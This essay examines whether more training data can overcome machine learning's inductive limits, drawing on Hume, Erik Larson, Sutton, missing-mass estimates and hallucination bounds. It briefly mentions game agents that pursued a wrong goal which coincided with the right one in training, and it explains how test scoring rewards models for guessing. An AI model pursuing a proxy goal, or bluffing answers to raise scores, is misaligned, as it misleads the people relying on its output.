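# Can more data overcome the inductive limits of machine learning?

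## The claim, and what "more data" can mean

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. A spam filter learns from messages that users have marked as spam. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text. Both programs have to apply what they learned from those examples to new cases, a step that philosophers called induction long before computers existed.

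Some critics argue that this dependence on induction limits what machine learning can ever do. They say a model can use only what its data contain, and that it learns common patterns far better than rare ones. The obvious response is to supply more data. Whether that works depends a good deal on what "more" means, which people on both sides tend not to specify.

### Hume's problem

David Hume set out the difficulty with induction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in 1748. One of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* discusses, is bread. Every loaf of a certain appearance has nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next such loaf to nourish them too. Justifying this expectation seems to require the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which commentators call the Uniformity Principle.

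Hume thought there were only two ways to argue that nature will stay uniform, and that both fail. Pure reasoning fails because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes and the next loaf of bread is poisonous. Experience fails because arguing from nature's past uniformity to its future uniformity assumes the conclusion. Hume did not recommend giving up the expectation. He attributed it to custom, or habit, which he considered a sort of natural instinct, and he suspected that this instinct errs less often than slow deduction would.

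Philosophers still disagree about how much the argument proves. But it applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't by itself establish that machines have a limit that people lack. That conclusion needs a further premise, usually that people also reason by abduction, inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, and that nobody knows how to program abduction.

### How a model learns from examples

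A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. To train a model, a program goes through examples one at a time. For each example, it computes an output, measures how far that output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error. People have to supply the right answers for a spam filter, but a language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), so the text already contains the answers.

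Before training starts, engineers set aside some of the examples for testing. A model that does well on these held-out examples has learned something that applies to examples it hasn't seen, while one that does well only on its training examples has memorised them.

This test is sensible but limited, because the held-out examples come from the same pile as the others. Statisticians treat the pile as a set of draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. A low error on held-out draws is good evidence of a low error on further draws from that distribution, but much weaker evidence about cases from elsewhere. A filter that learned from office email in 2015 may do badly on text messages in 2026, a mismatch between training and use called distribution shift. The Uniformity Principle therefore comes back as the engineering assumption that future cases will come from the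 same source as past ones, which, unlike Hume's version, is often plainly false.

### Larson's three claims

Erik J. Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on software for human language, turned these worries into a specific argument in chapter 11, "Machine Learning and Big Data", of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard University Press, 2021). He told Mind Matters (2021), a website of the Discovery Institute, that neural networks date from the 1950s, and that the field took off when it did because the web, which consists of text and images, increased the amount of data in the 2000s. If data drove the progress, whatever limits the use of data also limits the progress.

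The empirical constraint is Larson's claim that a learner can use only information that can be extracted automatically from its data. One of his examples is a company name that only the context identifies as a company. A program for finding company names in the news might be designed to look only at capital letters and the word on either side. If the only clue that a surname is also a firm appears three sentences earlier, the program never receives it, and processing a million more stories the same way will not supply it. Larson made the point more broadly to TechTalks, a technology publication, in an article by Ben Dickson that The Next Web also ran as *Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (2021). He said that in machine learning "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak", and that many inferences people routinely make are not in the data.

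There are two complaints here. In the company example, the information exists but the program fails to pick it up, so a better program might succeed. In other cases, the information doesn't exist yet because the event hasn't happened. *The Un-Modeled World* (2025), an essay on machine learning and law, makes the second complaint, arguing that because people innovate without a plan, no model will ever predict the law perfectly. That seems right, but it is a fairly weak conclusion, since it rules out only perfect prediction and leaves open how close a model could get.

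Larson next claims that how well a model learns a pattern depends on how often the pattern occurs in the data. This is the frequency constraint, which he calls "the frequency assumption". He describes machine learning systems as "sophisticated counting machines", a line that Quillette's *The Case Against the Case Against AI* (2022) quotes with approval. For example, most people who write "great service" mean it, so a program that goes by the usual meaning will misread those who are being sarcastic. Larson also gives the example of a story about a robbery involving a taco, which readers find comic but a classifier files under crime, presumably because its words are mostly those of other crime stories.

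*Ghosts in the machine*, Ellen Broad's (2021) review of the book, describes a cleaner case. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, offered "the box is in the pen" as the kind of sentence a machine would fail to translate. Broad reports that Google Translate still rendered "pen" in French as *stylo*, a writing instrument, instead of *enclos*, an enclosure big enough to hold a box. She traces the error to the program's tendency to choose the statistically most likely word, which she points out also turned "she is a doctor" into a sentence about a man.

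Larson accepts that relying on frequency works in some settings. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* quotes him describing board games, which have fixed rules, as "a kind of bell-curve world" where the best moves are also the ones that most frequently lead to wins. He objects that the world outside games has no such rules, and that a crowded street differs from a Go board in more than size.

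Saturation, the last of the three, is the point at which adding data no longer improves performance. Looney's *What Rose Petals Teach Us about Induction* gives an example from a dice puzzle, Petals Around the Rose. Players see a roll of five dice and its score, and have to work out the rule. The score is the number of "petals", or dots around a central dot, so a three counts two, a five counts four and every other face counts nothing. Looney gave a simple linear model the five numbers, and it did not improve over 1,000 examples. More examples would never help, because the model can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, whereas the true score goes up and down as the number rises. At best, the model can score each die at two-sevenths of its face value. That gives a five about 1.4 points instead of 4 and a six about 1.7 instead of 0, and accounts for roughly a tenth of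 the variation in the scores.

Looney also found models that cope well with the same rolls, so a plateau may be due to the learner and not the data. Larson infers from saturation that data-driven learning as such is running out, but for that he needs a reason to think that every learner would stop at the same place. Engineers fit curves to the fall in error as data grow. Those curves can show that a given kind of model is improving more slowly, but they don't by themselves show why.

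### What the examples assumed

Larson's examples mostly involve programs whose designers chose their features, the aspects of the input a program can take into account. Current language models learn which features of the text matter during training, and a mechanism called attention lets them relate any word in a long passage to any other. Pietsch, in a paper on language models and scientific method, still regards these models as inductive, but argues that they work by looking for what makes a difference to the outcome, which is the logic behind a controlled experiment. Pietsch adds that attention lets them find such differences far back in the text.

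An invented example shows why this matters for the frequency constraint. Suppose 1,000 customer reviews contain the words "great service", and 20 of them are sarcastic. A program that sees only those two words does best by labeling every review sincere, which is right 98% of the time. A million more reviews in the same proportion would not change that. Now suppose the program sees the whole review, and a complaint about a two-hour wait appears in 18 of the 20 sarcastic reviews and one of the 980 sincere ones. Sarcasm is still rare overall, but 18 of the 19 reviews with that complaint are sarcastic, so the program can now identify them as sarcastic while still relying on counts.

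Larson's predictions on this point have held up poorly. In November 2021 he gave a talk with an example in which a speaker tells an audience that, although computers can do impressive things, "they will be sorry if they bought one of this year's models". Any listener knows that "they" means the audience, not the computers. Mind Matters (2021) reported from the talk that computers have an incredibly hard time with such questions and so will never achieve artificial intelligence. Five years later, Larson wrote in his newsletter essay *After AI* that the AI company Anthropic "impressively went about answering the hard natural language questions" he had posed in the book.

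Larson's admission deserves some weight because he had the most reason to withhold it, but he gives no score, names no model and does not go through the questions one by one. He also says that Anthropic included the book in its training data, which is why he has joined a class action against the company. The model may therefore have been trained on the questions together with a discussion of the answers. Researchers call it contamination when training data contains test questions, answers or close variants.

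Even if the improvement is real, as it very probably is, some of Larson's case still holds. Language models still learn by induction, and Penguin Random House's description of his forthcoming book with Chee-We Ng, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, still describes leading models as relying on "statistical induction at scale". In 2024, *Embers of autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, reported that models that handled hard material well could make mistakes when counting words or reversing a list, and traced such failures to the models' training in predicting text. Those were older models, so the individual failures may be gone, but the idea that the training task affects which tasks are easy for a model does not depend on any one of them.

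A longer context also helps only when it contains the answer. Cybernetic Forests' *No Mathematical Theory* observes that, because of irony, the same sentence can have its literal meaning or the opposite, depending on who says it. If nothing in the text reveals who is speaking, reading more of it will not show which meaning is intended.

Larson does not justify the step from "hard" to "impossible". A reviewer for the Independent Institute noted that he makes a good case that nobody knows how to program abduction, but offers no solid argument that nobody could. The reviewer would have changed the book's subtitle from *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do* to *Why Computers Don't*.

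### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from rewards for their actions), stated the best-known opposing view in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, but that learning and search, general methods that exploit growing computing power, keep working better in the long run. In The Next Web's summary, the hope is that bigger networks trained on more data will eventually overcome their limits. Larson replied there that scaling up is "fundamentally flawed as a model for intelligence" because learning and search both leave out abduction.

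Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" concerns computation at least as much as data, though people often cite it as if it said that more data is enough. A chess program that looks twelve moves ahead instead of eight plays better without any additional recorded games. Over the past few years, developers have usually increased model size, computation and data together, and changed the training methods as well. So when a newer model succeeds where an older one failed, the extra data may not be the reason. To find out whether it is, researchers have to vary the data and keep everything else the same.

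Larson's recent account of what happened is surprisingly close to Sutton's. In *After AI*, Larson credits the leap in language ability to removing constraints on the models, huge amounts of computing power and the capture of nearly everything people have written online. He now regrets that this success taught us nothing about our own minds. That regret may be fair, but it differs from his complaint in the book, which was that the method would not succeed.

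### Four kinds of added data

To return to Hume's bread, suppose a program must predict whether a loaf will nourish or harm, and has records from one bakery that uses only wheat.

The easiest data to add is same-source data, meaning more examples from the same training distribution, such as more loaves from the same bakery. These examples refine what the program has already partly learned, and they eventually include the bakery's occasional bad batch. But they will never include rye bread, because the bakery makes only wheat. Rye can carry ergot, a poisonous fungus, and ten million wheat loaves give the program no more information about ergot than a hundred would.

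Wider data come from sources, settings or combinations that the earlier data lacked. Here that means records from other bakeries, some of which use rye. The program can now detect that people who ate dark loaves fell ill more often. It still can't determine whether the loaves made them ill, because the people who ate dark bread were mostly poor and had other reasons to be ill.

Interventional data would help show whether a particular flour makes people ill. Someone bakes two batches that differ only in the flour, hands them out at random and records who falls ill. Deliberately changing the flour separates its effect from the effects of everything that usually goes along with it. Passive records can sometimes support the same conclusion, but only with extra assumptions about what else was going on.

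Self-generated data are data the learner produces itself, by acting, searching or writing. Their value depends almost entirely on how they are checked. A program that trains on a million loaf reports it made up learns nothing about bread and may reinforce its own mistakes. The Bullshit Machines, a critical guide to language models, predicts serious problems of this sort as text by human authors runs short and models train on their own output. A Go program that plays against itself is much better off, because the rules decide who won. Larson's remark that games "are closed by rules" explains why self-generated data work there. It also suggests that they might work in mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof, and in software, where a test passes or fails, but no such check exists for sarcasm.

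These kinds of data overlap. A robot that tries different grips produces data that are both self-generated and interventional. If it has only held cups before, its first grip on a pair of scissors also produces wider data.

The amount of data matters as much as the kind, and "with unlimited data" is a different condition from "with attainable data". "With unlimited data" assumes a source that one can sample forever, something like the hypothetical infinite population that the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in 1922. Even the rarest case such a source can produce will eventually appear. Attainable data are what someone could actually collect, given the people, money and years available. If a kind of case occurs once in ten billion examples and the world holds one billion, a proof that the learner succeeds with unlimited data is true but of no practical use. The Bullshit Machines guide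 is talking about attainable data when it warns that extreme events won't be in the training data. Larson, by contrast, says that machine learning remains inadequate "no matter how fast computers get", which sounds like a claim about unlimited resources and needs much stronger support.

Even unlimited data is data of a particular kind. An endless stream of text, for example, will not include a fact that no sentence records. If "unlimited" instead means every possible case together with its right answer, the program can look up the answer without needing to generalise.

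### How the dispute becomes untestable

Training sets are too large for anyone to read, and often secret. Someone who believes in scaling can therefore always say that a model failed because it needed more or better data, and a critic can always say that a model succeeded because something close enough to the answer was in its training data.

Larson says current systems capture human writing and pattern it so that they can regurgitate it later. This lets him account for their right answers to his own puzzles without conceding anything about induction. The same thing happened on a small scale in a forum discussion of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. One reader first thought that progress on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles he took to be Larson's main example, had overtaken the book, but then found others suggesting that the programs had only gamed the test. On the other side, people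 who hope that bigger networks will "eventually" overcome their limits give no date, so no failure can count against their view.

Both explanations are plausible, because models do fail for lack of data and do repeat what they have read. The problem is that each side usually offers its explanation after seeing the result.

Someone who thinks more data will remove a limit should say in advance which kind of data, roughly how much, and how far the error on a named task should fall with the model and computation held fixed. For the stronger claim that models generalise, the prediction has to include cases that the new data leave out. If adding French and German sarcasm improves a model's performance on Italian sarcasm, that is evidence that the model has generalised beyond the cases it was given. If only the French and German scores improve, the critic was right that more data only extended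 that model's coverage.

Before anyone runs the model, critics should list the tasks it will still fail after training on a stated body of data. The frequency constraint implies that models will still do worse on rare patterns than on common ones, even when the rare ones have become numerous in absolute terms. The empirical constraint implies that no amount of data will help with questions whose answers the data don't contain. Critics who expect saturation have to say at what level of error the curve will flatten, and why a different learner's curve would flatten there too. Both sides need to agree in advance on how they will search the training data for the answers and what they will count as a close variant of a test question.

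Larson did some of this in 2021, when he published specific sentences that he said computers could not handle. His prediction seems to have failed. A prediction that includes the word "eventually" can't be shown to have failed, because it sets no deadline.

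## The mathematics of rare cases

More data from the same source will contain more examples of the rare patterns that the frequency constraint concerns. For simple learners, one can calculate how much more data is needed to make up for the patterns' rarity. It can be four times as much or billions of times as much, depending on how the rare cases are distributed.

### Counting what nobody has seen

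Suppose a birdwatcher writes down the first 20 birds that visit a garden: nine sparrows, five pigeons, three robins, a wren, a jay and a heron. Other species also visit the garden but haven't been seen yet. The missing mass is the total probability of everything not yet seen, which here is the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not on the list.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of things that nobody has recorded, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of observations whose species was recorded exactly once. The wren, the jay and the heron each occurred once in the 20 records, so the estimate is 3 out of 20, or 15%. To see why this works, suppose that a record picked at random came last. Its species would have been new at that point only if it appears nowhere else on the list,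 which is true of three of the 20 records.

The method does not require knowing which species exist or how common they are. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite proofs that its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, whatever the distribution. With 20 birds the estimate is very rough, while with a million it is usually within a fraction of a percentage point. But it holds only for the source that produced the list, so the birdwatcher's 15% applies to this garden in this season and may not hold in the next county.

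### How slowly a long tail shrinks

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) used the missing mass to work out how fast a very simple learner improves. The learner memorises the label of every example it sees, gives the stored label when an item comes up again, and fails on new items. If item k has probability p_k, the chance that it is absent from n examples and then comes up next is p_k × (1 − p_k)^n. Summing this over all items gives the learner's expected error, which is also the expected missing mass.

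When all items are equally common, the error disappears quickly. With 1,000 equally likely items, about 37% are still unseen after 1,000 examples, but only about 0.005% after 10,000.

Most collections are far more uneven. In English text, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third, a pattern called Zipf's law. Hutter considers long tails in which the k-th most common item has a probability proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number. When a is smaller, rare items make up more of the total probability.

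After n examples, the learner has almost certainly seen the items whose probability is well above 1/n, and has probably missed those well below it. The boundary lies where k^−(1+a) is about 1/n, so k is about n^(1/(1+a)). The items beyond any boundary K have a combined probability roughly proportional to K^−a. Substituting the boundary for K shows that the missing mass falls roughly as

n^(−a/(1+a)).

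For a = 1 the exponent is minus one half, so a hundred times the data cuts the missing mass tenfold. Smaller values of a give much worse results:

| a | Data needed to halve the missing mass | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.2 | 64 times as much | 1 million times as much |
| 0.1 | about 2,000 times as much | 100 billion times as much |

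Hutter also calculates the formula's constant factors. With a = 1, the missing mass is about 0.09% after a million examples. With a = 0.1, it is about 34% after a million examples and still about 18% after a billion.

Word frequencies come close to a = 0. In the first 20,469 words of a book that Hutter analysed, more than half of the different words appeared only once. (The Good-Turing estimate would instead divide the number of such words by all 20,469.) However, a cannot be zero for an endless list, because the probabilities would add up to more than one, so the list must end or its probabilities must eventually fall faster. The book has a finite vocabulary, and the memoriser's error on it eventually fell faster than the formula predicts. The formula therefore describes the period in which new items keep turning up, which can be very long.

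Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he thinks it captures a true reason for the slow improvement in engineers' fitted scaling laws. Its least realistic feature is that the learner never generalises, so knowing everything about "cat" doesn't help it with "kitten".

A learner that can pick up rules may behave quite differently. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's curve with the curve for data generated by a layered grammar. One such grammar might have three levels, ten symbols on each level and four rules for rewriting each symbol as a pair of symbols on the level below. It could produce 163,840 different strings. A memoriser would need to see nearly all of them, but a network that learns the rules needs on the order of 10 × 4³, or 640, examples. The network's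 error stays high for a while and then drops steeply, and experiments with deep networks confirmed where the drop occurs.

The frequency constraint depends on what one counts, because a rare string made of common parts need not be hard to learn. Most sentences in a book occur only once, but readers have no trouble with them because the words and constructions are familiar.

### From missing facts to false statements

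Hutter's memoriser gives no answer when an item is new. A language model usually answers anyway, and researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala asked how often this has to happen with arbitrary facts, such as the fact that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If the training data do not mention her lunch, a model cannot work out what she ate from the rest of the data.

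Their answer applies to calibrated models, meaning roughly that their probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. A calibrated language model gives unseen facts about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution, which is the missing mass. But the model cannot distinguish true from false lunches among those absent from its training data, and vastly more of them are false. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to false statements, so the model produces them at a rate close to the missing mass.

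Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reached a more general result by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. They mix true statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random false ones. They then turn the language model into a judge, which accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above a threshold. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that

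rate of false output ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of error separately. Every false statement that the judge accepts has a probability above the threshold, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all false statements, the model must generate falsehoods at least a tenth of the time. If the judge rejects a fifth of the true text because it falls below the threshold, then about a fifth of a calibrated model's own output falls below it too. Most of this output is false, because there are few true statements below the threshold and each has a tiny probability. Adding the two amounts gives the inequality, which has a factor of two because true and false statements each make up half of the judge's test.

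With arbitrary facts, the judge can't do better than chance on people absent from the data. The inequality then gives a singleton bound, which says that, apart from some corrections, the rate of false output is at least the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts occur once, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

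The 20% refers to errors about people whose birthdays don't occur in the text at all. The people whose birthdays occur once stand in for them, just as the wren, the jay and the heron stood in for unseen species. The model may have memorised every birthday that occurs once. The 20% is also a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a body of text mentions 200 people's birthdays once each and 50 celebrities' birthdays 800 times in total. Four fifths of the people occur once, but the singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

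The corrections can also be large. The full theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts a term that shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. With a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model is guaranteed an error of at least about 8% with a million birthday examples, and at least about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error stays close to the singleton rate, so the bound for facts of this kind is about as strong as it could be.

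The assumption that base models are calibrated is reasonable but not certain. If too much or too little of a model's output fell above the threshold, scaling the probabilities up or down would reduce its training error, and training tends to make such improvements. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But Kalai and Vempala point out that those measurements used multiple-choice questions, whereas their theorem concerns calibration over whole pieces of information that a model writes.

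### Why arithmetic is different

The singleton bound assumes that the facts follow no pattern. Knowing ten thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict the next person's. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers from other pairs and use it to work out that 572 is less than 120,523, even if nobody had written that down before Kalai and Vempala used it as an example. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about such systematic facts, however rare each one is.

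Many facts are less arbitrary than birthdays but less systematic than arithmetic. A person who eats the same lunch every day is predictable, and a model that learns the habit will invent fewer of that person's lunches. Most published articles are listed in several places, including CVs and online indexes, so references to them should have a low missing mass even though they look arbitrary. The bound therefore allows a model to get nearly all of them right, yet language models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause, so a shortage of examples may not explain every error about an obscure subject.

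A letter-counting test supports the same warning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, its answer was always two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models learned from similar data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the error came from the model rather than from a shortage of words containing D.

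The singleton bound therefore supports only part of Larson's case. It supports the frequency constraint for birthdays, obscure addresses and unremarkable details in the minutes of public meetings. His own examples, such as sarcasm and ambiguous pronouns, usually come with clues that link new cases to old ones, so the bound does not apply to them. They may still be difficult, but Larson would need a different argument to show it.

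### The claim that every model must hallucinate

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue much more broadly that every computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its design and however much data it learns from. They define a hallucination as any difference between the model's answer and the correct one.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. Every model is wrong infinitely often if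 the correct answer to question 100 is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the first 100 models, and likewise for every other question. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes the model with more training.

The proof is valid, but its "correct answers" are whatever the models don't say. It shows that any such list of models would all get some conceivable set of truths wrong, but not that birthdays, chemistry or French grammar are truths of this kind. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, but that doesn't settle whether anyone would ever ask the questions on which the models fail.

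They do identify some tasks that are out of reach, such as listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. There are more than a quadrillion such strings of length 50, so no existing model could write them all out, and neither could a person. The diagonal argument also applies to every program that always gives an answer, including one whose rules an engineer wrote by hand without examples, so it doesn't establish a limit specific to learning from examples, which is what critics of machine learning need.

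*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument and adds the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. This argument is sound, though again it applies to all software.

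Two other parts of their case are flawed as printed. Their proof that models fail on infinitely many questions chooses which model to contradict at question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof is guaranteed to contradict each model only once. (Xu and colleagues' proof avoids this mistake.) They also state that learning many unrelated yes-or-no facts requires a number of examples that grows with one over the square of the permitted error, but their calculation shows only that this number is sufficient. For a million equally common facts and a permitted error of 1%, their formula gives about 184 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. If the data contain no mistakes, a memoriser has a 99% chance of having seen every fact after about 18 million examples.

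Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give the best reply to the diagonal argument. They accept that a model may fail on infinitely many questions, but observe that these questions can have a tiny total probability. If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many possible outcomes take more than 100 tosses, but nobody will ever see one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any set of truths, even one constructed to defeat the models, and for any fixed source of questions, a learner can make its probability of error as small as one likes if it has enough examples from that source, all with acceptable answers.

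The learner in Suzuki and colleagues' proof is a memoriser much like Hutter's, and they acknowledge that it can need an enormous amount of data. It has to see nearly every possible question up to a certain length, and with 26 letters and a space there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. They show that no other method can do much better in the worst case, unless one assumes something about the structure of language. The theorem refutes the claim that hallucination is inevitable however much data is used, but it is no reason to expect that an achievable amount would be enough.

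### Declining to answer and looking things up

A model can also avoid false statements by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and that replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, and their bound doesn't rule it out because it isn't calibrated in their sense, meaning that it isn't designed to reproduce the distribution of ordinary text. They therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world, which, as before, need not be ours.

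A model that abstains instead of guessing avoids false answers, but it still lacks information about rare things. If 20% of birthday questions concern people who are absent from the training data, such a model leaves about 20% of the questions unanswered. Abstaining helps the person asking, who can look elsewhere instead of trusting a wrong date.

Current tests also discourage models from saying "I don't know". Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns more on average (1/365 of a point) than admitting uncertainty, so developers who train for high scores end up encouraging guesses. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, and deducting points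 for errors. The deduction would be one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%, so random guesses at a birthday would lower the score on average. Models may not be able to recognise which of their answers are guesses, although Kalai and colleagues cite research in which signals inside a model helped predict whether its answers were accurate.

A model can look up a fact it doesn't know. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem for individual models does not apply when a model receives information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a search engine. A model that can search needs to find only one obituary when someone asks for a birthday, even if the birthday was not in its training data. In effect, the search adds data while the model is in use. It fails if nobody recorded the fact or if it turns up a different person with the same name.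 When it finds nothing, the model must again choose between guessing and saying "I don't know".

### Unlimited and attainable data

With unlimited data from the same source, the frequency constraint does not permanently limit the learning of facts that the source states consistently. The missing mass (the total probability of items not yet seen) shrinks towards zero whenever the possible items can be listed, even if the list is endless. Rare facts still always lag behind common ones, as the constraint implies. After n examples, the learner has seen the most common items thousands of times, but there are usually items with a probability of 1/n or less that it has probably missed.

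The long tail matters a great deal with attainable amounts of data. Ten times the data reduces the missing mass by about 68% if a = 1, by 32% if a = 0.2 and by only 19% if a = 0.1. A company that has already trained on most of the public web will struggle to find ten times as much text from similar sources, let alone 2,000 times as much. Larson is therefore right in practice about training for arbitrary facts in a heavy tail, and search is a more promising remedy for these than a larger training set. A model may need far less data for facts that follow rules, provided that it can learn the rules and that their parts are common. The proofs don't establish how much of what people ask belongs to each group, so researchers have to find out by measuring how closely accuracy follows frequency in real models.

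A small missing mass can also be misleading where errors are dangerous, because it weights each case by how often it occurs, not by how much harm it does. A drug reaction that kills one patient in a million adds only a millionth to the missing mass, so a medical model could have an excellent average score even if its training data contained no examples of the reaction.

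## The mathematics of what no sample size settles

The birdwatcher's list gets better with every visit to the garden, but some questions stay open however many records arrive, because two opposite answers would produce the same records. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. If it is not, a learner needs a different kind of data or an assumption that does not come from the data.

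### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He made up the word "grue", which applies to anything examined before a certain date and found to be green, and to anything else that is blue. Suppose the date is 1 January 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the first predicts that emeralds dug up in 2030 will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

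Goodman argued that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject it. He added the word "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2030 and to green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" artificial, because they would have to define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

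A million more emeralds this year would not distinguish the two rules. A single emerald from 2030 would, but it would not rule out a version of "grue" that switches in 2040. Each new observation eliminates some of the rules that fitted the earlier observations, but infinitely many remain. A learner therefore has to prefer some rules to others before it has any data, and this preference is part of its inductive bias.

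Engineers run into more ordinary versions of the problem. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass, then "cow" and "animal on grass" are equally good rules for labelling the photographs, and another million photographs of cows in fields won't separate them. More varied data helps, in particular cases where the two rules disagree, and a few photographs of cows on beaches would be enough here. Researchers have also trained game-playing agents that pursued the wrong goal because it had coincided with the right one throughout training.

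### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned this worry into the "no free lunch" theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with an example. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings, and before each bowl predicts from the earlier ones whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories of tasty and not-tasty bowls, and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method is right all three times in one history, wrong all three times in another, wrong once in three histories and wrong twice in the other three. So, averaged over the eight histories, predicting that the next bowl will be like the last one does no better than predicting the opposite.

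Tasting more bowls does not change this. Suppose a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds, of which the learner has tasted six. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these, both wrong in another, and one right in each of the remaining two. If it tastes a seventh kind, it still has only an even chance of being right about the eighth. Data help only by turning untasted kinds into tasted ones, which is how Hutter's memoriser learns.

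Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers usually choose between methods by cross-validation, which means testing each one on held-out examples and keeping the best. On Wolpert's reading, keeping the worst would be just as justified. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he treats two scientists as learning algorithms and finds no reason, before the data come in, to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

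The theorem averages over all 256 ways to label eight kinds of bowl as tasty or not, and it gives each the same weight. That is the same as tossing a fair coin for each label, so the six bowls that the learner has tasted carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the uniform average as an assumption that learning is impossible, and they see no good reason to make it. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that learning is possible only after one excludes such artificial cases.

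They do accept a weaker conclusion, that no method can go from data to predictions without some bias. But they point out that many standard methods were never meant to. Such a method takes two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. One can then ask whether the method uses the data well given those candidates. Suppose the user assumes that exactly one of the three features decides whether a bowl is tasty. Six rules satisfy that assumption. If it is true, three well-chosen bowls are enough to find the right rule and predict the other five kinds, and keeping the rule that fits best is clearly more sensible than keeping the one that fits worst. If the assumption is false, the method may still find the best of the six rules, but that rule might not be very good.

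This defence of the methods is convincing, but it doesn't explain where the candidate rules come from. A critic such as Larson could say that people supply them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that one very general preference, for simplicity, helps a great deal. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. At most about one in 500,000 strings of bits has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible data, so almost all of what it averages over is noise.

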